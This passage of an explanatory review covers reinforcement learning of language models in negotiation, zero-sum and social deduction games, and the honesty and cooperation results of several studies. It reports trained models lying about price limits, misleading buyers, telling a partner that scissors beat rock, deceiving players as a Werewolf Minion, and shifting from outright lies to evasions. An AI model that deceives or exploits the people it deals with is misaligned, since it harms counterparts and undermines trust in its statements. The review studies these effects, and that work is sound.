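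The seller's profit and total welfare rose together here. The total gain from a sale is the buyer's budget minus the seller's cost, so it is largest when the item goes to the buyer who values it most. The seller made more sales and directed nearly all of them to that buyer, so it must have increased the total gain, even though it kept most of that gain.

The result was less clear with five buyers and less predictable budgets. The trained seller still earned more than GPT-5.1 (0.540 against 0.400) and found the richest buyer more often. But it sold in only 70.7% of episodes, while GPT-5.1 sold in 95.1%, so most of its missed sales were possible. In each of those, the seller and a buyer missed a gain they could have shared.

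This study's examples also include false claims about limits. The trained seller told buyers it could not go below $34.99 for an item that had cost it $18.75, then sold the item for $32.50.

In both projects, a penalty reliably suppressed unwanted behaviour that could be defined exactly. Within about the first dozen updates, the penalty of −1 nearly eliminated bids over budget in the first study and sales below cost in the second. Neither reward penalised false statements.

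### Measuring honesty and credulity

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller bargain over an ordinary product such as a kilogram of rice. In each round, both submit a price and a message at the same time. As soon as the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices. If they haven't traded after six rounds, both get nothing.

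Each player has a limit, the worst price it should accept. For the rice, the seller's limit is between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's is between 2.10 and 3.00. The buyer's limit is always higher, so a deal is always possible, and the gap between the limits is the surplus to be shared. The experimenters varied whether both players knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. A player who didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from.

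GPT-5.2 then read each conversation, together with both true limits, and rated the players on two scales:

| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything it hears |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but with strong distrust |
| 2 | Withholds damaging information without misleading | Examines claims critically |
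| 3 | Is fairly open while still pursuing its own interest | Tends to trust |
| 4 | Helps the other side even at its own expense | Trusts fully, even at its own expense |

A score of 2 for honesty therefore describes a normal, discreet negotiator.

Five models played the game without training on it, and all fell short of that standard. When only one player knew both limits, that player's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, and the other player's average credulity was between 2.25 and 2.69. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 sold a loaf of bread for 2.30 dollars after insisting that it could go no lower, although its limit was 1.32 dollars.

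The misleading talk didn't help the models that used it. Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed player will take most of the surplus, but with all five models the less-informed player did. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits and the buyer did not, the buyer got 70% of the surplus. The uninformed players, who had no precise idea of what would be reasonable, made extreme opening offers, and the informed players drifted towards those offers.

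### Training one side for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The reward was the player's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained the buyer against an untrained seller, the seller against an untrained buyer, and finally both together. In the first two cases, the trained player was given both players' limits, while its partner was given only its own limit.

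They ran each experiment with GRPO and with CISPO, a related algorithm. GRPO stops adjusting a token once its probability has moved too far in one round of updates, while CISPO keeps adjusting it with a capped weight. To measure the effect of training, they replayed the same scenarios and limits with the trained and untrained versions, about 320 times for each information condition.

| Trained player and algorithm | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in the trained player's honesty |
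|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Both roles got much better prices but scored lower on honesty. The buyer paired with the GRPO-trained seller also became 0.46 points more trusting, although it had received no training. The seller had apparently found messages or offers that this buyer was less inclined to question.

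The seller trained with CISPO pushed prices so high that the average deal was slightly above the buyer's limit. Buyers, who had been getting 63% of the surplus, now lost money on average. The seller's success rate also fell by 28 percentage points. Part of the harm came from a buyer that would agree to pay more than the product was worth to it. In the multi-buyer study, the program intercepted such bids, so a seller could not profit from this mistake.

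Honesty fell even though training included a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, for moving away from the original model. This leaves open whether a larger penalty would preserve the original model's honesty, and how much it would reduce bargaining skill.

### Training both sides together

In the joint experiment, a single set of trained weights played both buyer and seller. Prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, by up to about a fifth of the surplus, although two equally skilled players might be expected to settle near the middle.

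When each player knew only its own limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 points with GRPO and by 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer became more credulous by about 0.15 in both cases. The same model played both roles, so it had learned to behave differently depending on the role in its instructions.

The jointly trained models also closed fewer deals, which reduced total welfare because every deal in this game creates a gain. The main text gives a loss of up to 0.14 of the available surplus, but according to the appendix, that figure is for the jointly trained seller against an untrained buyer. When the trained model played both sides, the reported losses were about 0.07 to 0.08. For example, when only the buyer knew both limits, welfare fell from 0.900 to 0.831 with CISPO.

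The loss is modest, but it is surprising if one expects training both sides to cancel out their advantages. Each player is rewarded only for its own share, so it can gain overall from a tougher demand that wins a better price in most games but occasionally prevents a deal. The other player also loses when negotiations break down.

### Deception, or just higher prices?

The paper concludes that maximizing profit and deceiving go together. The evidence comes from its training experiments. The untrained models provide none, since all five earned nearly the same average payoff when they played their own copies. This is inevitable in self-play, because one copy's gain from a better price is the other's loss. The honesty score used in the training experiments has a weakness.

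One published example compares the original Qwen3-8B with the version trained on both roles. Both bargain over the same bag of salt, and their messages are nearly identical, with each seller writing that it is looking for a fair price or a deal that suits both sides. The original seller's asking price is 5.50 dollars, and it gets an honesty score of 2. The trained seller's asking price is 7.00 dollars, well above the buyer's limit of 6.17, and it gets a 0. Miceli-Barone and colleagues remark that the training changed the offers more than the language.

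The score was meant to measure whether a player tells the truth about its limit, and this seller said nothing about its limit, although calling 7 dollars a fair price may well be misleading. Some of the measured fall in honesty may therefore be the judge's reaction to greedier offers. Counting explicit false claims about limits, which is possible because the true limits are known, would help to separate dishonesty from greed. Running the game without messages would also help, because if the trained models kept their profits, those profits would not have come from what the models said.

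An additional experiment suggests that a buyer can bargain almost as hard with less dishonesty. In the main runs, the researchers replaced the rewards in each group with their ranks from worst to best. When they trained the CISPO buyer on the raw rewards instead, it kept 87% of its price advantage, and its honesty fell by only 0.18 points, half as much as before. With GRPO the honesty loss hardly changed, at 0.30 instead of 0.35, so the improvement with CISPO may be partly due to chance. The CISPO result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a given profit requires a given amount of deception.

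### The reward or the setting

The setting alone is enough to produce misleading messages. The five untrained models had received no reward for profits in this game, but they had a role, a limit to protect, a counterpart who couldn't check their claims, and instructions to write down a private strategy before each message.

The game also penalizes honesty. The players negotiate only over a price, so revealing a limit gives the other side information to use against them. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, one player may care mostly about books and the other about hats, and telling the truth helps them find a division that suits both. That may be one reason Liao and colleagues saw no rise in false statements. Another may be that crude mistakes dominated their count. Each game in *Used Car Salesbots?* is also a single encounter, so a seller has no reputation to lose.

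The reward appears to have caused the further decline, because the situation stayed the same and honesty fell mainly in the trained player. With GRPO, the trained buyer's honesty fell clearly in both conditions, while the untrained seller's fell slightly in one and showed no significant change in the other. With CISPO, the untrained seller also became somewhat less honest in both conditions, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues consider the GRPO result more reliable.

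These experiments varied which players were trained, but every trained player received a selfish reward. Measuring how much the results depend on selfish rewards would require training the same model in the same game with different rewards, as Liao and colleagues did with λ, and then applying the honesty scale.

### Remedies the paper recommends

Miceli-Barone and colleagues call for careful reward shaping, honesty constraints imposed by a third party, or explicit training against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators. Their paper tests none of these, but its details show where some of them would run into difficulty.

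The most obvious change to the reward is to give the seller some credit for the buyer's gain. If the seller takes a share s of the surplus, and the buyer's share counts with weight λ, the seller's reward becomes

s + λ(1 − s) = λ + (1 − λ)s.

For any λ below 1, a higher price still earns the seller a higher reward. At λ = 0.5, shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 earn 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and a breakdown earns 0. These outcomes rank in the same order under a purely selfish reward, so a method that trains on ranks, as the main runs did, would receive the same signal and learn the same behaviour.

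With raw rewards, the change would have some effect because it widens the gap between a poor deal and no deal relative to the gaps between deals. The seller would have more reason to avoid breakdowns, which would increase total welfare. However, the seller would still gain from any lie that raised the price without endangering the deal.

A fine for false claims would work for the bread seller's statement that it can't go below 2.30 dollars, since the program can check it against the seller's limit. The two studies by Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest a model would learn such a rule quickly. But the seller also said that 1.50 dollars barely covered its flour and time, which misrepresents its costs without naming a limit.

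Catching such remarks requires a judge. If a developer used GPT-5.2's ratings in the reward, those ratings would no longer reliably measure the result. The judge would also have to distinguish dishonest messages from offers that are merely expensive. Otherwise, the penalty would train the seller to ask for less without making it more honest.

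## Zero-sum games used to train reasoning

Some researchers train models on games hoping to improve their answers to mathematics and science questions, whereas developers who train a model to negotiate usually want it to negotiate better. These researchers mostly use zero-sum games in which a program can determine the winner, so training requires neither raters nor problems with known answers. Debates and contests between an attacker and a defender can also be zero-sum, but they usually need a judge to decide who won.

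### One model in both seats

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had a single language model play both sides of three text games. *SPIRAL* appeared at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The games were:

- tic-tac-toe, in which both players see everything;
- Kuhn poker, a miniature poker with only a jack, a queen and a king, in which each player holds one card and bets on having the higher one;
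- Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, and each values these goods differently.

A trade in the third game can benefit both players, but SPIRAL bases the reward only on who wins, which makes this game zero-sum too.

At each turn, the model reads the game state and a prompt that specifies which player it is. It writes out its reasoning and then a move, which the program carries out. At the end, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then weights everything a player wrote, including its reasoning, by the player's advantage. The advantage here is the player's result minus a *baseline*, an estimate of its expected result.

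Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each role in each game and call this role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). Each baseline is a running average. After every game it becomes 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the new result.

Suppose the player who moves first wins 70% of games and the second player wins the rest. The first player's average result is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. A baseline shared by both players would settle at 0, because the game is zero-sum.

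| Result | How often | Advantage, shared baseline | Advantage, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 70% | +1 | +0.6 |
| First player loses | 30% | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second player wins | 30% | +1 | +1.4 |
| Second player loses | 70% | −1 | −0.6 |

With the shared baseline, the training signal averages +0.4 for the first player's output, even when its moves are ordinary, and −0.4 for the second player's. A second player who defends well still often loses, and training then discourages the good defence. With a separate baseline for each player, both averages are zero, and an unlikely win counts for more than an expected one.

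The effect of the shared baseline would average out over enough games. The probabilities of everything the model might write add up to one, so shifting the reward for all of it by the same amount doesn't change the average update. But each update in SPIRAL uses only 128 samples, which is too few for the effect to cancel out. *GameSmith* states formally that a baseline that doesn't depend on the player's actions leaves the average update unbiased and affects only its variance.

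The average squared advantage roughly measures this noise. If one player wins a share p of the games and there are no draws, this average is 1 with the shared baseline and 4p(1 − p) with separate ones. With separate baselines, it is 0.84 when p is 0.7 and 0.36 when p is 0.9, so they help most when one player usually wins.

When Liu and colleagues removed RAE, the model's reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 200 updates, until some outputs were little more than the word "bet". Its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. With RAE, the traces stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

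The average imbalance between the players looks too small to explain this collapse. Even at the end of a successful run, the first player won only 62.4% of the time, for which the formula gives 0.94. Some of the three games may have been much more lopsided than the average.

### Gains outside the games

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. Six cover mathematics, GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 winning trajectories from Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had played the same games against itself.

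| Starting model | Average before | After imitating 25,000 trajectories | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The abstract's "up to 10%" refers to percentage points on the two Qwen models. Self-play beat imitation on average for all five models, and doubling the imitation data didn't help Qwen3-4B-Base.

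Only base models, which have had no post-training, made large gains. The last two models in the table had already been post-trained, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. For another post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the paper claims an improvement of 2%, but the eight scores it lists average only one point higher than before. Some of the gain for base models may therefore come from learning to work through a problem and finish with an answer in the expected form, which other kinds of reinforcement learning could also teach.

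The opponent also mattered, so practice with the format can't be the whole explanation. After self-play in Kuhn poker alone, Qwen3-4B-Base reached a benchmark average of 43.4. When it trained on the same game against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark average fell slightly, to 33.4.

Liu and colleagues also looked for reasoning habits that might carry over from the games to maths. GPT-4.1 labelled the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This fits the idea that the games taught a general method, but training on maths problems might have increased the same habits.

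### Cooperative games and teams of models

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative game. Its model played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players depend on their partner's hints about their own cards. Both Hanabi players get 1 point for every card either of them plays successfully. An invalid move loses 10 points and ends the game, and a much smaller adjustment discourages long answers.

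Like SPIRAL, MARSHAL compares each player with others in the same role, but it also gives each turn its own advantage. It adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of these sums for the role. Suppose a Hanabi player takes three turns, which bring rewards of 1, 0 and 1. The sums are 2, 1 and 1. If the average for that role is 1, the advantages are +1, 0 and 0, whereas a single score for the game would treat all three turns alike. The second turn brought no reward itself, but its sum includes the reward for the card that followed, which is reasonable if the turn was a useful hint.

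Removing the separate averages for each role mostly hurt the models trained on tic-tac-toe or poker. It made little difference to the model trained on Hanabi, where the two roles earn similar scores. One would expect this, because a shared average is close to each role's own average only when the roles earn similar scores.

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which could already reason, and tested it alone and in two multi-agent systems. In MAD, models argue for different answers before a judge, and in AutoGen they work on a problem together. The table shows averages over seven mathematics and knowledge benchmarks.

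| Setting | Qwen3-4B | After SPIRAL | After MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.74 | 63.75 | 62.79 |
| MAD | 72.45 | 73.41 | 75.96 |
| AutoGen | 79.14 | 80.05 | 82.15 |

The headline figures in the conference version of *MARSHAL* are the largest gains from these systems: 10.0 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, in AutoGen; 7.6 on GPQA-Diamond in MAD; and 3.5 on average in MAD. The AIME test has 30 questions, so a 10-point gain is three more correct answers.

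MARSHAL's models beat SPIRAL's in both multi-agent systems but not when working alone, which suggests that they learned something about working with others. Yuan and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond in MAD supports this. The share they attributed to poor interaction, such as ignoring another model's input, fell by 11.5 percentage points.

There is less support for the paper's claim that competitive games prepare models for debate and cooperative games for teamwork. The model trained only on Hanabi did gain the least in MAD, but in AutoGen the poker model, which had never played a cooperative game, had the same average as the Hanabi model, 81.54.

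### Games or practice in reasoning?

Testing whether the games themselves matter requires comparing them with other reasoning practice of the same kind and amount. *GameSmith* (October 2026) includes such a control. A model writes its games by filling in parts of three templates based on SPIRAL's games. After automatic checks, 26 new games remained. With the three originals and their variants in rules, size and notation, the collection has 336 versions.

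Training begins with a smaller model imitating the reasoning and moves that Qwen3-32B produces when it plays the games against itself. In one control, the smaller model instead trains on the same number of tokens from Qwen3-32B's solutions to ordinary problems, written in the same output format. Competition mathematics makes up 43% of this material, and the rest covers logic and keeping track of positions and objects. Another control uses the games but deletes the reasoning before each move.

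| Average over 13 benchmarks | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
| Games without the reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| GameSmith's games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 47.9 |

On the first three models, training on SPIRAL's games and training on the ordinary problems gave scores within about a point of each other. Most of the improvement at this stage therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, regardless of the subject. Training on the moves without the reasoning made every model much worse. On Mistral-Nemo, training on the ordinary problems worked clearly better than training on either set of games.

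The games need no answer key, and training on GameSmith's larger collection still beat training on the ordinary problems by 1.7 to 3.3 points on three of the four models. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 in mathematics after training on that collection and 40.6 after training on the ordinary problems. The games contain no maths problems, though many require arithmetic to score a hand or a set of goods. Variety also helped, as the average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23 when the amount of data was fixed.

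GameSmith's control covers only imitation. The self-play that followed raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 62.5 to 64.9, but there was no equivalent run on ordinary problems. The nearest comparison is in SPIRAL, where the same base model scored 46.0 on the eight benchmarks after reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems and 44.5 after self-play. Training on the maths first and then the games gave about 48. SPIRAL did not match the two kinds of training as closely as GameSmith's control does, so how much competition adds to other reinforcement learning remains unclear.

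GameSmith's self-play needed a different baseline, called CRAB, because a run visits each of the hundreds of game versions only a few times, which leaves RAE's running averages with little data. CRAB combines the average result of other plays of the same game from the same seat with a prediction based on the rest of the collection. With four other plays, the two are weighted equally, so an average of +0.5 and a prediction of +0.1 give a baseline of +0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is. With RAE on the same games, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 62.7.

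### Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

Winning a game doesn't show whether the winner's reasoning would help elsewhere. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning tied to a game from reasoning that can transfer. For example, a poker player who folds because a bet usually means a strong hand is relying on a rule of thumb about poker, while one who lists the possible cases and compares their expected values is using a method that also works in mathematics.

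In STRATAGEM, GPT-4 reads games from self-play and gives each a score φ between 0 and 1 for how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. A second score, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on. If A is SPIRAL's advantage, the new one is

A · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

In the earlier example, the first player's win had an advantage of 0.6. That advantage rises to 0.8 if the reasoning is abstract and deepening (φ and ψ both 1). It falls to −0.2 if the reasoning is game-bound and static (φ = 0, ψ = −1), so training discourages the win.

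Oddly, though, the formula penalises a loss more when the reasoning is abstract and deepening. The first player's loss had an advantage of −1.4, which becomes −1.2 with abstract, deepening reasoning but only −0.2 with game-bound, static reasoning. Multiplying by φ therefore favours abstract reasoning only if players who use it win more often than the baseline predicts.

Feng and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, or from three correct answers to six. On the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, STRATAGEM scored 60%, compared with 45% for their own run of SPIRAL. But Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6% for SPIRAL on that test, averaged over 32 attempts per question. They had also reported 78.2% on the larger MATH500 benchmark, where STRATAGEM scored 76%. The advantage over SPIRAL thus depends on a rerun that did worse than the original. STRATAGEM also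 reintroduces a judge, so a model could learn to sound abstract.

### Games in which players hide their role

In social deduction games such as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to an opposing side, and the majority has to identify them by talking and voting. The hidden players usually have to deceive the others to win.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player among fixed models in six social deduction games. The player earned a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. This worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. The Assassin in Avalon, who can win by identifying a particular opponent at the end of the game, did improve steadily. It learned to say little more than brief words of agreement before that point.

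Rewards for narrower skills gave better results. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out each Avalon player's team from a transcript, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. They also trained models to deceive in One Night Werewolf, where the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's team does. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model playing the Minion when the other players voted for an innocent player of its choice. All five models improved at this, by between 2.1% and 28.7%.

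In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success training on wins and losses. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning turns by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning to train it in one seat against Gemma-3-27B, replaying each deal eight times to compare results from the same role and starting position. Its win rate on the three training games rose from 33.3% to 56.7% after imitation and to 81.1% after reinforcement learning.

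The score on three unfamiliar games rose from 38.6% to 54.4% in one run but ended at 38.1% in a second. Self-play had worked better than training against fixed opponents in SPIRAL and MARSHAL, but here it broke down after about 90 updates.

The hidden players learned to state known falsehoods less often than the model did after imitation (8% of their speeches instead of 13%) but to accuse players they knew to be innocent more often (34% instead of 22%). Players can use the game record to refute a false statement of fact more easily than a suspicion.

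He and colleagues then tested the model outside the games on AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to conceal unwelcome information. Imitation had already reduced outright lies from 62% to 47% of dialogues, and a long run of reinforcement learning reduced them to 31%. During that run, partial lies, such as evasions and omissions, rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful replies did not change significantly. Counting only outright lies would have made the model appear more honest. The fine proposed for negotiators, which covers only checkable false claims, might cause a similar shift.

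### What the researchers measured after training

Of these six studies, only the one by He and colleagues tested honesty outside the games. None of them reports whether the trained models still refused harmful requests.

Yuan et al. measured cooperation through Hanabi scores and results in AutoGen, but only between partners with the same goal. Their tests show how well a model coordinates but give it no opportunity to gain at its partner's expense. He et al. similarly found that players on the majority side learned to share information and coordinate their votes.

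*GameSmith* and *STRATAGEM* report only capability results: benchmark scores, success in games and, for *STRATAGEM*, human ratings of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues treated the Minion's deception as a skill, and their human raters judged strategic competence, persuasiveness and social usefulness.

Liu and colleagues also measured only capability, although one of their unfamiliar games, Truth and Deception, involves lying. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. After SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in this game against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%, which Liu and colleagues count as evidence that strategic skill transfers.

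## Repeated social dilemmas and training for reciprocity

Zero-sum games give the players no reason to cooperate, and jointly training both sides of a negotiation for profit led to fewer deals. In a repeated social dilemma, each player can return a favour or retaliate in the next round, so an agent may learn to cooperate because doing so earns it more points overall. Released models often give up moral behaviour in such games when it loses them points, according to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025).

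An agent that cooperated with everyone would be easy to exploit, so researchers have tried to train models for *reciprocity*, which means cooperating with partners who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who don't.

### Three versions of one dilemma

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the table near the beginning. Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about this game, so the researchers left its name out of the prompt and labeled the two moves A and B.

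In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, both players can see all the values, and at least one kind of item is worth more to one of them than to the other. They can't send messages. Both submit their claims at the same moment, and if they claim a and b of the same item, the first player receives

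10 · a / max(10, a + b).

When claims add up to more than ten, each is reduced in proportion. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, both players got nothing if their claims didn't match.

Piche and colleagues designed the third game, Trust-and-Split, to add conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately draws rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both submit their claims to the coins. Before the next round, the game reveals both hands and both claims, so a player who lied about its hand can expect its partner to find out.

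Suppose both players are truthful and leave all the coins to whoever holds the winning hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, which averages 50 each because the winning hands even out over time. If both claim everything, each receives five coins, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Similar calculations for the other cases show that all three games have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma:

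| Average points per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split, with truthful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two cooperators | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Each of two greedy players | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Greedy player facing a cooperator | 5 | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Cooperator facing a greedy player | 0 | 68.3 | 25 |

In Trust-and-Split, being greedy towards a truthful cooperator gains a player only 2.5 points per round and costs the partner 25.

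### Where ordinary training leads

In naive multi-agent training, each agent maximizes its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models this way, with self-play and a multiplayer version of GRPO. Every model ended up with roughly the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started out more cooperative and drifted down to that payoff. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before falling to the greedy payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and moved directly to it.

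The rules of a repeated game don't force this outcome, since two players can keep each other cooperating by retaliating, but the retaliation has to be strong. If two players have been cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, one that defects once gains 2 points immediately. If it then returns to cooperating, its partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 3 points to it, or 2.7 with a discount factor of 0.9. For a player that looks only one round ahead, defecting has no net benefit if it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating by at least 2 / 2.7, or 74 percentage points. A model that reacts more mildly than this teaches its partner, which in self-play is the same model, to defect.

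In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models truthfully reported their hands to each other and then claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the other model would have claimed all the coins regardless of the message.

Qwen-2.5-7B learned to lie when Piche and colleagues trained it against a more trusting partner. The partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which ran with low reasoning effort and did not learn during the experiment. Qwen did badly for about 50 updates, but then its reward rose while its partner's fell. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a published example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that Qwen was lying.

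Training against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, produced the same kind of exploitation in a single run. A model that reasons for longer might catch this lie, since it is easy to check whether scissors beat rock. The experiment still shows how much honesty can depend on the partner. The reward was the same as in self-play, but the partner now believed false claims, as the gullible buyers did in the invented seller example.

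### Taking account of the partner's reaction

Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for how its actions change what the other agent learns. The first such algorithm, LOLA (2018), simulates the other agent's next learning step and works out how the agent could influence it. The computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) introduces a method that needs less computation. It assumes that the partner tries to maximize its own return and more often chooses actions from which it expects a high return. That return depends partly on what the agent does afterwards, so the agent can give the partner more reason to repeat an action by rewarding it in a later round, or less reason by punishing it. The agent should therefore reward the actions that benefited it and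 punish those that harmed it.

Two quantities are enough to express this. The agent's own advantage in an earlier round indicates whether that round went well for it, and the partner's advantage in the present round indicates whether the present move helps the partner. Advantage Alignment multiplies them and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. If A¹(t) is agent 1's advantage in round t and A²(t) is its partner's, agent 1 trains on

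A¹(t) + β · γ · A²(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A¹(k), where the sum covers all earlier rounds k < t.

The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. When β is 0, the method is the same as naive training.

Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. Suppose the partner took advantage of agent 1 in the previous round, which gave agent 1 an advantage of −2, and agent 1 now makes a move that gives the partner +1. The added term is

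1 × 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × −2) = −1.62.

Even if the move has an advantage of +1 for agent 1 itself, the total is −0.62, so training makes it less likely. The other combinations of signs work in the same way:

| Value of the added term | The present move helps the partner (+1) | The present move hurts the partner (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| **The previous round went well for agent 1 (+2)** | +1.62 | −1.62 |
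| **The previous round went badly for agent 1 (−2)** | −1.62 | +1.62 |

This resembles *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. When Duque and colleagues used this method to train small neural networks on the prisoner's dilemma, the networks learned to play much like tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term vanishes when the two policies already form a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a reason to expect stable outcomes, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The method can therefore steer agents away from greedy play while they still vary their behaviour, but the added term has no effect once both agents always defect.

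Multiplying two advantages also creates a loophole, because an agent that has done badly and then hurts its partner gets a positive added term. Piche and colleagues found that with a large β, agents could increase this term by making their own results worse. For each game, they therefore chose from three values of β the smallest that reliably kept agents from playing greedily: 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

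Duque and colleagues' method also covers games with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for this case, which sums the extra terms for all the other agents. But the agent's own past enters the formula as a single total, so a loss that one partner caused also counts against the others.

### Adapting the method to language models

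In a ten-round game, the prompt for each round contains everything that has happened so far. GRPO usually compares answers to the same prompt, which would require replaying the game several times from every round. Piche and colleagues instead play several complete games from the same random seed, so the players have the same hands or item values in each game. A player's advantage in a round is its return from that round onwards minus the average return from the same round in the other games.

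If a player scores 60, 50, 40 and 30 points from some round onwards in four games with the same hands, the advantage in the first game is 60 − 40 = +20. Comparing games with different hands would give the player credit for drawing well. He et al. similarly controlled for luck by replaying each deal of their social games. The comparison is only approximate in later rounds, because by then the players may have behaved differently across games.

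The second addition is a buffer of past opponents. In half of the training games, on average, the agent plays an earlier version of itself, which prevents it from learning to play well only against its latest copy. Storing these versions takes little space because training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model.

Piche and colleagues removed each component in turn and trained Qwen-2.5-7B three times for each variant. The table shows average points per round when the agent played its own copy:

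| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, every run became greedy, so practising against older versions does not produce cooperation by itself. The buffer was also needed in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without it fell back to the greedy payoff. The shared-seed baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where agents trained without it hardly improved on the original model because the noise from private hands and free conversation hid the effect of their moves. The shared seed makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random element.

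### How the trained agents treat other players

Piche and colleagues ran the full method eight times per game and then paired the agents with other players. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, where players have to talk, the greedy players came from naive training, and the cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Each cell gives the first player's average points, then the second's:

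| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment agent and its own copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
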